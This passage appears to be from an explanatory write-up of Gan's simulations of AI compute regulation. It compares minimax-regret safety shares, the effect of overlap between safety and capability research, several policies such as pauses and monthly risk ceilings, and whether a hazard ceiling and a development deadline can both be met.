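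The exercise covers 13 technologies, but it tests only constant divisions on a grid. The best plans Gan found change over time, and a division between the grid's steps might beat the best one on it. The exercise also holds fixed the underlying hazards and the valuation of customer services, and it treats full redeployment and no redeployment separately. Gan repeated it for 12 other sets of parameters and found regret of at most 1.13 points where safety work doesn't advance capability, but in each repeat the regulator knows which set is right. A regulator who didn't know the research share or how to value services could choose the wrong source of compute, and the regret figures don't include that mistake.

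### When safety work also advances capability

Regret is largest for technologies in which safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount of compute spent on capability research. AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio when it treats a 25% safety share as equivalent to an extra 5% for capability research.

Most of that regret comes from leaving part of the budget unused. Under the fixed division, the overlap raises the risk by only about 0.6 points, from 58.1% to 58.7%, but it also makes the takeoff end sooner, so customers lose less than the budget allows. A regulator who knew about the overlap could use the difference for more safety research and reduce the risk to about 53%. One who doesn't know has to choose a division that would stay within the budget if there were no overlap.

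Knowing whether the overlap exists would cut the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. This comparison holds only for this choice and leaves out the resources needed to find out.

The overlap would also be hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, but the figure relies on best-effort labels. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and proposes requiring companies to publish work done with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a 5% minimum,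 low enough to be harmless if all of it went to capability research, and raising it if the results look good.

Overlap weakens some policies more than others. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan adapts the AI Futures Project's proposals so that each delays development by up to a year. The table shows how many percentage points each policy takes off a 75% risk. A negative number means the policy raises the risk.

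| Policy | Fitted productivity | A quarter of that productivity | Fitted productivity, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 58.6 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 48.7 |
| Only older models used for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 6.8 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | −23.9 |

AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of its options if governments can carry it out well, but the cap does badly in these simulations. In Gan's version, a lab that reaches the cap slows down and moves the spare compute to safety research. If safety and capability research overlap, that work also advances capability, so the lab may have to cut safety research to slow down. A real company could instead meet the cap by adding safety research earlier or using safer methods, which is the flexibility AI Futures Project wants.

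Restricting AI research to older models has a political advantage that the simulations don't measure. It slows a fast takeoff much more than a slow one, so people who doubt a fast takeoff is coming have little reason to oppose it and could support it without agreeing on p. But Gan finds that the restriction adds most of its delay late, when running the current model is already dangerous. If safety research is weak, those extra months do more harm than good.

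### Two promises that may conflict

The productivity of safety research barely affects which constant division of compute is best, but it can determine whether a regulator can keep a promise. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a joint promise that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month (about 1.6% for each of three companies) and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late.

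Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling takes ln(57), or about 4.05, units of knowledge. At the fitted productivity, a lab that spent all its compute on safety would gain about 0.236 units a month and need 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 57% of the fitted value (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline.

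Half the fitted productivity is therefore too little. At that productivity, the constant split chosen by minimax regret still had zero regret, meaning no available option did better, but the risk was 88%. Ranking the available options requires less knowledge than guaranteeing a particular level of safety.

The 57% is also optimistic, because it assumes the lab spends all its compute on safety for 30 months and still develops the final model. Gan describes a plan the lab could actually follow, in which it spends the first year entirely on safety and then repeats the full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety.

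This plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether a workable policy exists. If half of the early knowledge no longer protects against the final model, the plan needs productivity of about 107% of the fitted value.

The 57% figure falls to 50% for a 36-month takeoff. It stays the same whether the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the risk fell and the ceiling didn't, the promise would be easier to keep.

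Keeping both promises doesn't guarantee much safety. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. In the simulation, the year-of-safety plan leaves only an 8% risk at the lowest productivity for which it works, because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

Under the plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough, and the loss would fall to 4.1%. The risk would still be about 8% at the fitted productivity. Better evidence about safety research could therefore cut customers' losses by about two thirds, though it would hardly change the best constant division of compute.
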